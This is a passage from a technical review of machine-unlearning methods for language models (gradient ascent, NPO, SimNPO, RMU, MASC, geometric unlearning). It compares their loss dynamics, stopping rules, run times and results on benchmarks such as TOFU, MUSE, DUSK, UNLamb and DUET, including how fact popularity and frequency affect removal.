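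To soften the collapse, Wang and colleagues multiplied each token's log-probability by its probability p raised to a power α. If each update treats that weight as a constant and α is 0.5, the push becomes √p × (1 − p). This is strongest at a probability of one third and fades as the token becomes unlikely, which they compare to early stopping. A token at 0.99 still receives a push of only 0.01, so the weighting does not speed up the slow start.

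NPO starts as slowly as gradient ascent. Differentiating its loss gives a push of 2σ(βr)(1 − p), which is the gradient-ascent push times a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as r falls. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 0.24 when r reaches −20. Wang and colleagues found that NPO's effects were much smaller than those of gradient ascent and faded much sooner.

Because r covers the whole answer, NPO works differently on short and long texts. In a 40-token passage, r reaches −20 once every token has fallen to about 61 percent of its original probability. In a three-token answer, every token must fall to about 1/790 of its original probability. The factor also applies equally to every token in an answer, so training on that answer can nearly stop while the word that carries the fact has hardly changed. If a few filler words become so unlikely that r falls to −40, the factor drops to 0.04, and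 "beekeeper", still at a probability of 0.99, receives a push of only 0.0004.

In SimNPO, the factor doesn't depend on the answer's total length. With β at 0.5, the factor falls to about 0.18 once the typical token has a probability of 0.01, whether the answer has three tokens or 40. SimNPO also divides the gradient by the number of tokens, so each token's probability falls more slowly in a long answer than in a short one.

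RMU's pull on an activation is proportional to the activation's distance from the target direction, so it is strongest at the first step. The loss doesn't include answer probabilities. The speed at which recall falls is hard to predict from the formula because it depends on how the later layers respond to the altered activations.

### A stopping rule inside the loss

None of these losses determines when to stop training. Researchers usually train for a fixed number of epochs, save several checkpoints and test them afterwards. Di Gennaro and colleagues propose MASC (margin self-correction), which uses the same quantity to train the model and to end the run.

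At each position in a forget-set answer, MASC gives the model the correct text so far and compares the logit of the correct next token with the logits of its strongest rivals:

$$m = \beta z_{\text{target}} - \log \sum_{v \in S} e^{\beta z_v}.$$

S contains the k most likely tokens other than the target, where k is usually ten, and β here sets how much the most likely of them dominates the sum. With β at 1, this margin is zero when the target is as likely as all the tokens in S combined. A position counts as suppressed when the target's share of the combined probability of the target and S is at most a threshold ρ, or equivalently when m ≤ log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

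The forget loss at each position is zero once the margin is slightly below that threshold and rises linearly above that point, so the push on a dominant token is constant. "Beekeeper" gets the same push at 0.99 as at 0.80, so MASC avoids the slow start of gradient ascent. Each step also raises the rivals, which gives the model other answers to replace the old one. A retain term keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

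During training, the program calculates the share of positions not yet suppressed in 8 to 16 forget-set examples outside the current batch. The run ends the first time this share falls to a tolerance α or below.

Di Gennaro and colleagues prove a bound on exact reproduction. With β at 1, if at least a share 1 − α of the T positions in an answer are suppressed, then

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \le \rho^{\lceil (1-\alpha)T \rceil}.$$

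Leaving tokens out of the comparison can only raise the target's share, so its true probability is at most ρ at each suppressed position and at most 1 elsewhere. Multiplying these limits proves the bound. With ρ at 0.5 and α at 0.2, a 40-token passage has at least 32 suppressed positions, so the chance of reproducing it exactly is at most 0.5³², or about one in four billion. The bound for a three-token answer is 0.125, so the rule gives little protection against stating a name, although it strongly protects against copying a page.

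The actual experiments on TOFU used looser settings, with ρ at 0.70 and α at 0.475. The bound is then about 0.0006 for 40 tokens and 0.49 for three. A word with a probability of 0.65 also counts as suppressed, although greedy decoding would still produce it.

The bound applies to one answer, but the stopping rule averages over a sample. With α at 0.475, the run could end while seven of 16 sampled answers were completely intact, if the other nine were fully suppressed. It could also end with "beekeeper" intact in an answer where the words around it had changed, because the rule weights every token equally. Each check draws a fresh sample, so the run can end early if a sample happens to contain weak answers. Di Gennaro and colleagues also point out that the bound does not cover rewordings of the answer.

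They also tested whether the rule could end other methods' runs. After the same number of forget-set tokens, the share of unsuppressed positions had fallen steadily under MASC but hardly at all under gradient difference and SimNPO. They conclude that the rule works only with a loss designed to reduce that share. The slow start may be part of the reason, because the other methods may not have trained long enough by then to move their confident tokens.

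A small change in the stopping rule can leave a model recalling much more of what it was meant to forget. When Di Gennaro and colleagues raised the number of rivals from 10 to 1,000 on TOFU, the run ended at step 74 instead of 82, and ROUGE-L recall on the forget set was 0.635 instead of 0.300. A thousand rivals have a larger sum, so the target can meet the threshold with a higher logit. Utility on other data barely changed. A user who checked only the stopping signal would have considered both runs finished.

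### Running times and final scores

Di Gennaro and colleagues timed MASC and six other methods on one H100 GPU, using the published settings for the other six. In *Less is More*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) timed several of the same methods on an A100 GPU, along with their own method, geometric unlearning. It trains the model so that its activations on prompts about the target resemble its activations on prompts it declines to answer.

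Di Gennaro and colleagues (H100 columns) and Tan and colleagues (A100 columns) both removed 10 percent of the TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B, so their results can go in one table. Recall is the ROUGE score on the forget set. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts, so it is zero if any of the nine is zero.

| Method | H100: minutes | H100: recall | H100: utility | A100: epochs | A100: minutes | A100: recall | A100: utility |
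|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.976 | 0.628 | – | – | – | 0.623 |
| Retrained reference | – | 0.399 | 0.613 | – | – | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 5.1 | 0.670 | 0.459 | 7 | 9.0 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | 15.1 | 0.402 | 0.561 | 10 | 26.2 | 0.005 | 0.617 |
| NPO | 14.3 | 0.634 | 0.533 | 10 | 15.2 | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| SimNPO | 9.0 | 0.651 | 0.596 | 10 | 32.3 | 0.432 | 0.553 |
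| RMU | 5.1 | 0.920 | 0.618 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.097 | 0.030 |
| MASC | 1.5 | 0.371 | 0.666 | – | – | – | – |
| Geometric unlearning | – | – | – | 8 | 31.3 | 0.058 | 0.598 |

The recall and utility scores are roughly comparable because the benchmark, starting model and forget set are the same. The times in minutes are comparable only within each group, since the hardware and code differ between groups. Epochs can be converted to steps only if the batch size is known, and a step of gradient difference takes longer than one of gradient ascent because it also processes retained examples.

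The same method produced very different results in two studies. RMU left recall at 0.920 and the model almost undamaged in one study, but lowered recall to 0.097 and destroyed nearly all utility in the other. Gradient ascent left recall at 0.670 in one study and 0.023 in the other. The methods' settings, including the length of the run, evidently matter as much as the choice of loss, and ranking methods by speed means little when they stop at such different points.

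MASC came close to the reference model's recall in a tenth of the time gradient difference took. Part of the saving came from training only LoRA adapters. With full fine-tuning, MASC took 2.3 minutes, less than half the time of the next fastest method, and left a similar recall of 0.391. The timings exclude the search for good settings. The tolerance α was 0.475 on TOFU, 0.55 on the MUSE news articles and 0.10 on the books, so one value does not suit every dataset.

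Final recall under MASC varied much more than run length. Over five random seeds on TOFU, MASC stopped after 80.4 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 steps. The standard deviation of final recall was 0.142, about five times that of the next most variable method. Two runs of similar length could therefore end with quite different recall, perhaps because the small sample did not represent all 400 questions.

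A model with a low recall score can still differ from the reference model. TOFU tests for such differences with a metric called *forget quality*. For each question, it computes the ratio of the probability of wrong answers to that of a correct paraphrase, then tests whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models. A high p-value means there is no statistically significant difference between the two sets of ratios. The p-value was about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for MASC and below 10⁻¹⁶ for the other methods.

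Di Gennaro and colleagues measured the following times and scores on MUSE. The scores are out of 100 and cover questions about the forget set and the retain set.

| Method | News: minutes | News: forget | News: retain | Books: minutes | Books: forget | Books: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 66.5 | 54.9 | – | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained reference | – | 32.6 | 55.3 | – | 30.3 | 68.7 |
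| Gradient ascent | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 42.0 | 25.3 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
| NPO | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain term | 67.7 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
| SimNPO | 31.3 | 45.8 | 37.0 | 44.1 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| RMU | 17.9 | 47.8 | 42.0 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 60.8 |
| MASC | 2.3 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 1.1 | 30.9 | 65.3 |

On the books, MASC ended very close to the reference model after 40 steps. On the news articles, it stopped too late, after about 69 steps. By then its forget-set score was well below the reference's, and its retain-set score had fallen by more than half, further than for any other method that did not collapse completely. A stopping rule based only on the forget set cannot detect this drop in the retain-set score.

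In the news results, wording was also much easier to remove than facts. After more than an hour of training, NPO with a retain term had lowered the score for continuing the articles word for word from 57.3 to 6.3, but the score on questions about the same articles had fallen only from 66.5 to 51.8. This difference is hard to explain by too little training alone, since the word-for-word score was already far below its target, the reference's 20.3.

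### The effect of model size

Di Gennaro and colleagues also ran MASC and SimNPO on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first taught each model the TOFU authors and then removed a tenth of those authors. They described how the scores change with model size by fitting power laws of the form CNᵃ, where N is the number of parameters in billions.

During the learning stage, larger models memorised more, and their recall improved more on the original questions than on reworded ones. Recall grew with model size with an exponent of 0.269 on the original questions and 0.111 on the reworded ones.

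After unlearning, recall was about the same at every model size. The fitted curve for MASC rises from 0.39 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.41 at 7 billion, and the curve for SimNPO stays at 0.38. Fitted utility increased with size, from 0.40 to 0.60 for MASC and from 0.42 to 0.62 for SimNPO. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that larger size mainly helps a model keep its other knowledge and does not systematically change how much of the target knowledge remains.

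The evidence that recall scores stay level across model sizes is weaker than the evidence that utility rises. The curves, fitted to only four sizes, explain less than half of the variation in recall but more than 96 percent of it in utility. MASC also stops every model at the same share of suppressed tokens, which would tend to produce similar recall scores at any size.

Models with equal scores may also retain different amounts of knowledge. Before any training on the authors' data, the smallest model scored 0.198 and the largest 0.425, since larger models are better at guessing plausible answers worded like the correct ones. A score of about 0.4 after unlearning is twice the untrained score for the smallest model but slightly below it for the largest. Part of any rise above the untrained score may come from the style of the answers, which a model also learns from the retained authors. Measuring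 how much comes from knowledge of the forgotten authors requires a reference model of each size, retrained without them.

Tan and colleagues used geometric unlearning to remove 20 percent of a benchmark's data from Llama models of different sizes. An 8-billion-parameter model needed more epochs to converge than a 1-billion-parameter one, but it kept more of its accuracy on retained data throughout. A fixed number of epochs chosen on a small model could therefore be too few for a larger one.

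### Stopping at a peak, a damage limit or convergence

In an early step-by-step comparison in 2024, Ma and colleagues used five methods to remove single TOFU authors from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Each author has 20 questions, so with batches of four, an epoch took five steps. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.00001 and measured the results every five steps up to step 25. With more steps of gradient ascent, recall, answer probability and multiple-choice accuracy all fell, both for the target author and for everything else they tested. Gradient difference slowed the damage to real authors and world facts. As in Maini and colleagues' experiment, knowledge of other invented authors was damaged more than knowledge of real authors and world facts. This happened under every method, which suggests that knowledge from a brief fine-tuning is easier to damage than knowledge from the original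 training.

Ma and colleagues compared final results at the point where forget quality first peaked. This rule is sensible because the target is the reference model's behaviour, but it requires having that model. The test is also weak with only 20 questions per author. Even the original model got a p-value of 0.03, compared with around 10⁻²⁰ in tests on 400 questions.

At that peak, gradient ascent had lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.991 to 0.001, and NPO with a retain term had lowered it to 0.034. *Preference optimization*, which trains the model to reply "I don't know", quickly taught the new reply but left much of the old knowledge in place. Recall fell to 0.015, the lowest of all five methods, but the correct answer still had a probability of 0.349. When the model chose between one correct and five incorrect answers, it was right 52 percent of the time, compared with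 66 percent before unlearning and about 17 percent for guessing.

The choice of forget-set questions can also limit what a run removes. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 questions and answers that the model generated about each author, as a company might do if it lacked the original training data. After NPO with a retain term, the probability of the original answers was 0.508 instead of 0.034. Longer training on the generated questions might not remove facts that none of them mention.

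Larger sets of generated questions improved forget quality but reduced utility for every method except preference optimization. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop in utility to the additional training steps. They trained for six epochs with batches of two, so 10 questions took 30 steps and 40 questions took 120.

The number of steps may also explain why Tan and colleagues found small TOFU forget sets harder to remove. They suspected a weaker and noisier training signal and raised the learning rate tenfold for most methods when removing only two authors. But two authors also provide only a tenth as many steps per epoch as twenty, so the higher learning rate keeps the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps roughly the same.

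Jeung and colleagues stopped their runs based on collateral damage. Their benchmark, DUSK, contains invented profiles of 120 professors spread over five documents. Sixty appear in all five, each time in a different writing style, and each document has 12 more who appear nowhere else. The model should unlearn one document by forgetting the 12 professors unique to it while keeping the 60 who also appear in the others.

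Each run used a learning rate of 0.00001 and ended at the first epoch in which the score on facts found only in the retained documents fell below 70. That score was 88.7 before unlearning and 84.8 for the reference model. Gradient ascent and plain NPO stopped after three epochs, NPO with a retain term after four, and RMU after 30. If each profile was one training example, an epoch at the batch size of 32 was about four steps, so the three-epoch runs lasted only about 11 steps.

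None of the nine methods had removed the target facts by then. On facts unique to the deleted document, the model scored 83.8 before unlearning, and the reference model scored 5.2. The score was still 24.3 after gradient ascent, 43.0 after NPO and 55.1 after RMU. Answers in DUSK are single words or short names, so shared wording raises scores less than it raises ROUGE scores on TOFU. The gap to the reference model is therefore fairly direct evidence of residual recall. About a quarter of the original gap remained after gradient ascent, and nearly two thirds remained after RMU.

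The stopping rule was meant to end the runs at similar levels of damage so that the methods could be compared, but checking once per epoch was too coarse. The retained score ranged from 50.7 to 69.6 when the runs ended. NPO with gradient descent on the retain set ended at 51.1 after its fourth epoch. It must still have been at 70 or above after the third, so it lost at least 18.9 points in one epoch. Plain NPO stopped at 69.6, so its higher score on the target facts, 43.0 compared with 27.1, may partly reflect an earlier stop.

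More epochs would probably have removed more of the target facts, but the model was already losing facts it should have retained. Gradient ascent had lowered the score on professors who appear in all five documents from 98.6 to 50.7, although the model should have kept all of them. It had also lowered the ROUGE-L F1 for continuing the deleted document to 0.225, below the reference's 0.355. As on the MUSE news articles, the model had lost more of the wording than necessary but still kept many of the target facts.

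Tan and colleagues trained until convergence instead, and found that a long run can still fail if it changes the wrong part of the model. They applied geometric unlearning to different layers of Llama 3.2 1B and measured *extraction strength*, the share of an answer that the model can complete exactly when given the beginning. Training the last layer took 22 epochs and lowered extraction strength to 0.182. Training the last two layers took 27 epochs and lowered it to 0.172, and training the last five took 35 and lowered it to 0.165. The runs on the first layer, the first five layers and the middle layer each lasted 40 epochs and ended at about 0.5, so the model could still complete about half of an answer. The identical counts suggest that these three runs reached a limit on training time without converging, but they still trained for nearly twice as many epochs as the last-layer run.

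## One, two or three epochs on popular and rare facts

The base models behind TOFU knew nothing about its invented authors, so TOFU cannot be used to test whether a famous fact takes more unlearning than an obscure one. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests this on real facts. Its benchmark, UNLamb, has 11,600 questions from the public database Wikidata, ranked by how often people view the Wikipedia page about each question's subject. The top 5, 10 or 15 percent of questions form the popular forget sets, and the bottom 5, 10 or 15 percent form the rare ones. These sets contain 582, 1,160 and 1,750 questions respectively. The questions between the two extremes form the retain set.

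Page views are a rough substitute for how often a fact appears in the training data, a frequency other researchers have counted directly. The ranking also depends only on the subject, so a minor detail about a famous film counts as a popular fact.

Borisiuk and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on all 11,600 questions, for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002. They then unlearned each forget set with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO or RMU. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters in both stages. Before unlearning, the 8B model had a ROUGE-L recall of at least 0.97 on every forget set.

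### Between too little and too much

Borisiuk and colleagues tried one to five epochs. One was typically too few to remove the facts, and three or more severely damaged the model, so they used two, at a learning rate of 0.00003. Their tables contain no scores for other epoch counts, but they did vary the learning rate on the largest forget sets. Each cell below gives the 8B model's recall on the target facts, then on the retain set. Both were 0.97 or higher before unlearning.

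| Method and target | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, rare | 0.941 / 0.985 | 0.021 / 0.038 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Gradient ascent, popular | 0.499 / 0.842 | 0.012 / 0.019 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Gradient difference, rare | 0.959 / 0.988 | 0.569 / 0.772 | 0.454 / 0.728 |
| Gradient difference, popular | 0.997 / 0.990 | 0.209 / 0.562 | 0.183 / 0.546 |
| NPO, rare | 0.954 / 0.988 | 0.316 / 0.492 | 0.047 / 0.187 |
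| NPO, popular | 0.942 / 0.985 | 0.059 / 0.223 | 0.012 / 0.139 |
| RMU, rare | 0.931 / 0.978 | 0.895 / 0.909 | 0.741 / 0.354 |
| RMU, popular | 0.986 / 0.974 | 0.979 / 0.943 | 0.818 / 0.310 |

With gradient ascent on rare facts, the lowest learning rate removed almost nothing, and doubling it removed almost everything, including facts the model should have kept. This fits gradient ascent's pattern of starting slowly and finishing rapidly. An untested rate of 0.000015 might have given a better result, but there may be no good setting for this combination, since recall of the target and retained facts fell almost equally.

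The retain term in gradient difference made the drop smaller. When the learning rate rose from 0.00002 to 0.00003, gradient difference's scores changed by at most 0.12, while NPO's score on rare facts fell by another 0.27. At the highest rate, RMU damaged the retained facts far more than the facts it was supposed to remove.

### Larger forget sets also mean longer runs

Borisiuk and colleagues recommend a forget set of about 10 percent. At the standard learning rate, gradient ascent on rare facts left recall at 0.905 for the 5 percent set, 0.633 for the 10 percent set and 0.000 for the 15 percent set. They conclude that the smallest set was too small to cause forgetting reliably.

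But every run lasted two epochs, so the larger sets also got more steps, as on TOFU. The paper doesn't give the batch size. If it was 32, the three runs took about 36, 73 and 109 steps. With any fixed batch size, the 15 percent run took three times as many steps as the 5 percent run, the same number as six epochs on the smaller set. Two epochs was too short for the smallest set and, with gradient ascent, ruinous for the largest, so it doesn't work as a general rule for how long a run should last.

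The published scores allow a partial check of whether set size matters apart from the number of steps. The 15 percent run at a learning rate of 0.00001 has the same product of steps and learning rate as the 5 percent run at 0.00003. For gradient ascent on rare facts, the two runs ended with similar target recall (0.941 and 0.905) and retained recall (0.985 and 0.988). In this case, the product of steps and learning rate accounts for nearly all of the apparent effect of set size.

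The training budget, meaning steps multiplied by learning rate, doesn't explain all of the difference in recall in other comparisons. On popular facts, the same pair of gradient ascent runs ended at 0.499 and 0.993. The 15 percent run at 0.00002 also has the same budget as the 10 percent run at 0.00003, yet on rare facts it left much less recall under gradient ascent (0.021 compared with 0.633), NPO (0.316 and 0.763) and gradient difference (0.569 and 0.852). Under RMU it left more (0.895 and 0.726). Perhaps unlearning a larger set of questions does more damage to the weights they share. The budget is also an unreliable measure for LoRA, and a warm-up of fixed length would take up a larger share of a shorter run.

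### Are popular facts harder to remove?

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them causes more collateral damage. Their scores for the 10 percent sets support the claim about collateral damage better than the claim about difficulty. The next table shows recall after unlearning as a fraction of recall before it, because the smaller models started with much lower recall.

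| Share of recall left | Popular: 1B | 3B | 8B | Rare: 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 22% | 11% | 19% | 12% | 24% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 71% | 64% | 99.8% | 81% | 23% | 88% |
| NPO | 28% | 66% | 41% | 46% | 22% | 79% |
| RMU | 78% | 65% | 88% | 80% | 88% | 75% |

On the 8B model, gradient ascent and NPO left much less of the popular facts than of the rare ones, while gradient difference and RMU left more of the popular facts. But gradient ascent on popular facts also lowered retained recall from 0.989 to 0.409, compared with 0.867 after gradient ascent on rare facts. A fair comparison would stop both runs when retained recall has fallen by the same amount.

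Borisiuk and colleagues varied λ, the weight of the retain term in gradient difference. With λ at 0.30, retained recall ended at 0.94 in both runs, while target recall was 0.68 for popular facts and 0.77 for rare ones. Popular facts were therefore slightly easier to remove for the same damage to retained facts. But they were far more sensitive to λ. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.40 moved recall from 0.23 to 0.92 on popular facts and only from 0.71 to 0.80 on rare ones. This sensitivity made the right setting harder to find for popular facts under this method.

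RMU is the better example of resistance. It lowered recall of the retained facts to about 0.6 in both cases, but left recall of the targeted facts at 0.882 for popular facts and 0.726 for rare ones. All these runs used a single random seed, so small differences could be due to chance.

The damage was greatest for other facts about the same subjects. After gradient ascent on popular facts, recall was 0.318 on these related facts and 0.409 on the whole retain set. Recall was higher (0.564) on questions that shared an answer with the forget set, probably because those answers are common and easy to guess. Even the fine-tuned 1B model, which scored only 0.129 on the retain set before unlearning, scored 0.348 on these questions. General benchmark scores barely changed. The same run lowered the 8B model's MMLU accuracy only from 0.670 to 0.659.

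Google's Gemma 7B behaved differently under the same settings. Gradient ascent lowered its recall on rare facts from 0.458 to 0.246 but on popular facts only from 0.910 to 0.854, and all four methods left a larger share of the popular facts than of the rare ones. Under gradient ascent and NPO, this is the reverse of the Llama result, although Borisiuk and colleagues describe it as mirroring that result. Gemma's retained recall stayed at about 0.50 when gradient ascent targeted popular facts, so that run had changed the model very little. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have removed more.

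### No simple rule for model size

On popular facts, the share of recall left didn't rise or fall steadily with model size under any of the four methods. The 3B model had the highest share under NPO and the lowest under the other three methods. On rare facts, the share changed steadily with model size only under gradient ascent, where larger models kept more.

Even that pattern is weak evidence, because the small models had barely learned the rare facts. After fine-tuning, recall on them was 0.160 for the 1B model and 0.211 for the 3B model, compared with 0.969 for the 8B model. Gradient difference left the 1B model with 81 percent of its recall, which was a drop from 0.160 to 0.130. The larger models also learned more of the popular facts from the same fine-tuning, so a difference between sizes could come from how firmly each model had learned the answers.

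Collateral damage further complicates the comparison. After NPO, the 3B model kept 66 percent of its recall on popular facts but only 37 percent on the retain set. The 8B model kept 41 percent on popular facts and 84 percent on the retain set. The 3B run had therefore already badly damaged recall on the retain set, though it had removed less of its target than the 8B run.

Borisiuk and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They write in the abstract that popular facts are harder to remove from larger models, but their first takeaway is that unlearning is most effective on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Their claim that 8B is the smallest meaningful size for this kind of test is easier to defend. Only one model in UNLamb had learned both popular and rare facts, so the results cannot establish a general relationship between model size and unlearning. Recall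 scores on TOFU are also similar across Qwen2.5 models, which gives no sign of such a relationship.

### Does the model store popular facts many times?

Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that popular facts are harder to unlearn because the model stores them redundantly. The training data repeats a famous fact in many documents, so the model encodes it in many ways, and a run that suppresses one of them leaves the others. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how the models store facts. The explanation also implies that popular facts should take longer to unlearn under every method, and the results for gradient ascent and NPO on the 8B Llama model contradict this.

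Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, offer a similar explanation for scientific claims. They found that claims from papers less deeply rooted in the training data were easier to remove, but their evidence for the cause is also indirect.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) provides a more direct test. It compares forgetting in runs that remove only the target facts with forgetting in runs that also remove the facts supporting them. For example, if a model can infer a person's nationality from their birthplace, the second kind of run also removes the birthplace. This tests redundancy between related facts, though a model could still encode a single fact in several places.

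Two other explanations don't require redundancy. The first is the model's confidence, since gradient ascent takes longer to remove answers that the model gives a higher probability. *What Happened in LLMs Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (2024) found that little-viewed Wikipedia articles produced larger training gradients than popular ones. Unlearning might therefore start more slowly on popular facts because the model predicts them better.

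The second concerns collateral damage. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured how similar the gradients of forget-set examples are to those of retain-set examples. When they are similar, an update that removes the forget set also harms the retain set. In "grokked" models, which kept training long after fitting their data and then began to generalise, the gradients overlapped less and unlearning was more selective. If popular questions in UNLamb have gradients closer to those of the retain set, that alone could explain the extra damage.

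Measurements on individual facts could help distinguish between these explanations. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a difficulty score for each example, whereas UNLamb has only a ranking by page views.

### What the first fine-tuning changes

UNLamb fine-tuned all its models on the questions that the unlearning runs then targeted. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model's recall was 0.536 on the popular 15 percent and 0.051 on the rare 15 percent, so nearly everything it knew about the rare facts came from fine-tuning. Its knowledge of the popular facts came partly from earlier training. UNLamb therefore compares facts that differ in when the model learned them as well as in popularity.

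An earlier benchmark from the same group, first published in February 2026, separates the two. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) introduced DUET, also called DUAL, a set of 28,600 Wikidata questions that Llama 3.1 8B could already answer at least approximately. They ran the same unlearning methods on the original pretrained model and on a copy fine-tuned with LoRA on all the questions. Their popularity score adds up Wikipedia link counts for the subject and the answer, which produces some odd rankings. The fact that Cayenne is in France scores slightly higher than the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, presumably because France has so many links.

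The main experiment removed 482 popular or 482 rare facts about cities over two epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002. Here too, one epoch removed too little and three epochs did too much damage. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the target facts.

| Model and facts | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained, rare | 0.691 | 0.476 | 0.465 | 0.450 |
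| Llama, pretrained, popular | 0.766 | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.922 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, rare | 0.987 | 0.350 | 0.756 | 0.428 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, popular | 0.935 | 0.206 | 0.220 | 0.364 |
| Gemma, pretrained, rare | 0.515 | 0.267 | 0.421 | 0.472 |
| Gemma, pretrained, popular | 0.698 | 0.032 | 0.141 | 0.429 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned, rare | 0.973 | 0.337 | 0.342 | 0.298 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned, popular | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.965 | 0.961 |

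Unlearning unexpectedly raised the pretrained Llama model's ROUGE score on popular facts. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the run worked like extra training on familiar material. But when they had a DeepSeek model grade the same answers for accuracy, the score fell from 0.915 to about 0.80 under all three methods, which points to a simpler cause. The run probably raised the ROUGE score by changing how the model phrased its answers, while making it forget a few of the facts. Similarly, NPO on rare facts raised the pretrained Gemma model's score on retained facts from 0.445 to 0.643, although the NPO loss includes no training on retained answers.

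The DeepSeek grades still support the claim that popular facts are harder to remove from the pretrained Llama model. After unlearning, the model kept 87 to 89 percent of its accuracy on popular facts and 60 to 63 percent on rare ones. Under gradient difference, the graded accuracy on retained facts was about the same in both runs (0.760 and 0.747), so a gentler run doesn't explain the gap.

After fine-tuning, the order reversed. The Llama model kept about 30 percent of its graded accuracy on popular facts and between 66 and 74 percent on rare ones. This matches what gradient ascent and NPO did to the 8B model in UNLamb. A company that wants to remove facts a model learned in its original training therefore cannot rely on UNLamb to show which facts will be harder to remove.

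Gemma again breaks the pattern. In its pretrained version, popular facts lost a larger share of their score than rare ones under every method. In the fine-tuned version, popular facts survived gradient difference and NPO almost intact, much as they did in UNLamb. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that differences between the models' architectures may matter, or that Wikipedia links reflect Gemma's training data less well.

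The results also depend on how the model learns the questions. In the version of the paper published in July 2026, Borisiuk and colleagues also fine-tuned all of Llama's weights instead of training LoRA adapters. Popular facts then scored 0.997 after NPO at a learning rate of 0.00002, compared with 0.364 after LoRA fine-tuning. Doubling the rate lowered the score to 0.214. At the higher rate, popular facts scored lower than rare ones under all three methods. Under gradient difference, they scored 0.044, compared with 0.942 for rare facts.

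Both benchmarks also make unlearning easier in one respect, because they teach each fact as a single question-answer pair and then target that same pair. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that unlearning works better when a model has learned facts as self-contained units. Facts scattered across web pages and books lack that structure.

More training might still remove popular facts from a pretrained model. With the same training budget, NPO changed the pretrained Llama model's internal activations on popular facts only about a third as much as it changed the fine-tuned copy's. But a higher learning rate didn't help with UNDIAL, a method that trains a model on its own predictions after adjusting their logits. Raising the rate from 0.000001 to 0.00005 changed the pretrained model's score on popular facts from 0.771 to 0.780, slightly above the 0.766 it had before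 unlearning.

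## Facts seen often survive twenty epochs of unlearning

UNLamb and DUET estimate how well known a fact is from Wikipedia page views or links, and their unlearning runs last two epochs. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) controlled how often each fact appeared in a model's training data and ran unlearning for twenty epochs. They expected frequent facts to be harder to remove because repetition strengthens what a model has learned. They tested this first on small models whose training data they wrote themselves, then on a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data.

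### Ten thousand invented biographies

Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and that employer's city. Each biography states these six facts in six sentences, always in the same order. A program picks a pattern for each sentence from about 50 options, so one person can have many differently worded biographies. There are also six questions about each person, such as "Which company did Natalie Schneider work for?"

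Half of the people formed the retain set. The rest were split into three groups of about 1,670 people each. Biographies of the frequent group appeared ten times as often as everyone else's, with newly chosen sentence patterns. Biographies of the infrequent group and the third group, which served to measure collateral damage, appeared at the normal rate.

The researchers then trained four GPT-2-style models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. They trained each model for 100 epochs on every biography but only on the questions about the retain set. Questions about the other people therefore tested whether a model could use facts it had seen only in biographies. By the end, the models scored about 99 percent on completing biographies and about 80 percent on these questions. The frequent group's score rose sooner but ended close to the others.

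All these scores are ROUGE-L. The answers are short, as in DUSK, so shared wording affects the scores less than on TOFU. The employers come from a list of 500 companies, so a guess would rarely be right. A high score after unlearning is therefore good evidence that some knowledge remains, even without a retrained model for comparison.

Each unlearning run targeted one kind of fact in one group, such as the employers of everyone in the frequent group. The forget set contained only questions about that fact and the answers. The retain set contained the same question about the retained people. The run used no biographies.

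The runs lasted 20 epochs with batches of 16. If each batch held 16 forget-set questions, that is about 104 steps per epoch and 2,100 in all. At the learning rate of 0.0002 used for the two smaller models, each weight could move by at most about 0.42. This is about 700 times the limit in the TOFU runs with 62 steps, and 3,500 times the limit in the Harry Potter run. The comparison is loose because small models usually need higher learning rates, but a small training budget probably doesn't explain why facts survive these runs.

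### The answers disappear but the biographies remain

Gradient ascent on employers in the 20-million-parameter model lowered the question score to well below 20 percent for both the frequent and infrequent groups, with almost no difference between them. But the model kept about 20 points more of its biography completion score for the frequent group. Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern for other facts and model sizes, and under SimNPO.

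The forget loss lowers the probability that the model names a person's employer when asked a question. It lowers the probability of the same employer in a biography only to the extent that both predictions depend on the same weights. In twenty epochs, the model trained against each answer 20 times in question form and never in biography form. More epochs would repeat the same questions, which the model already answered badly.

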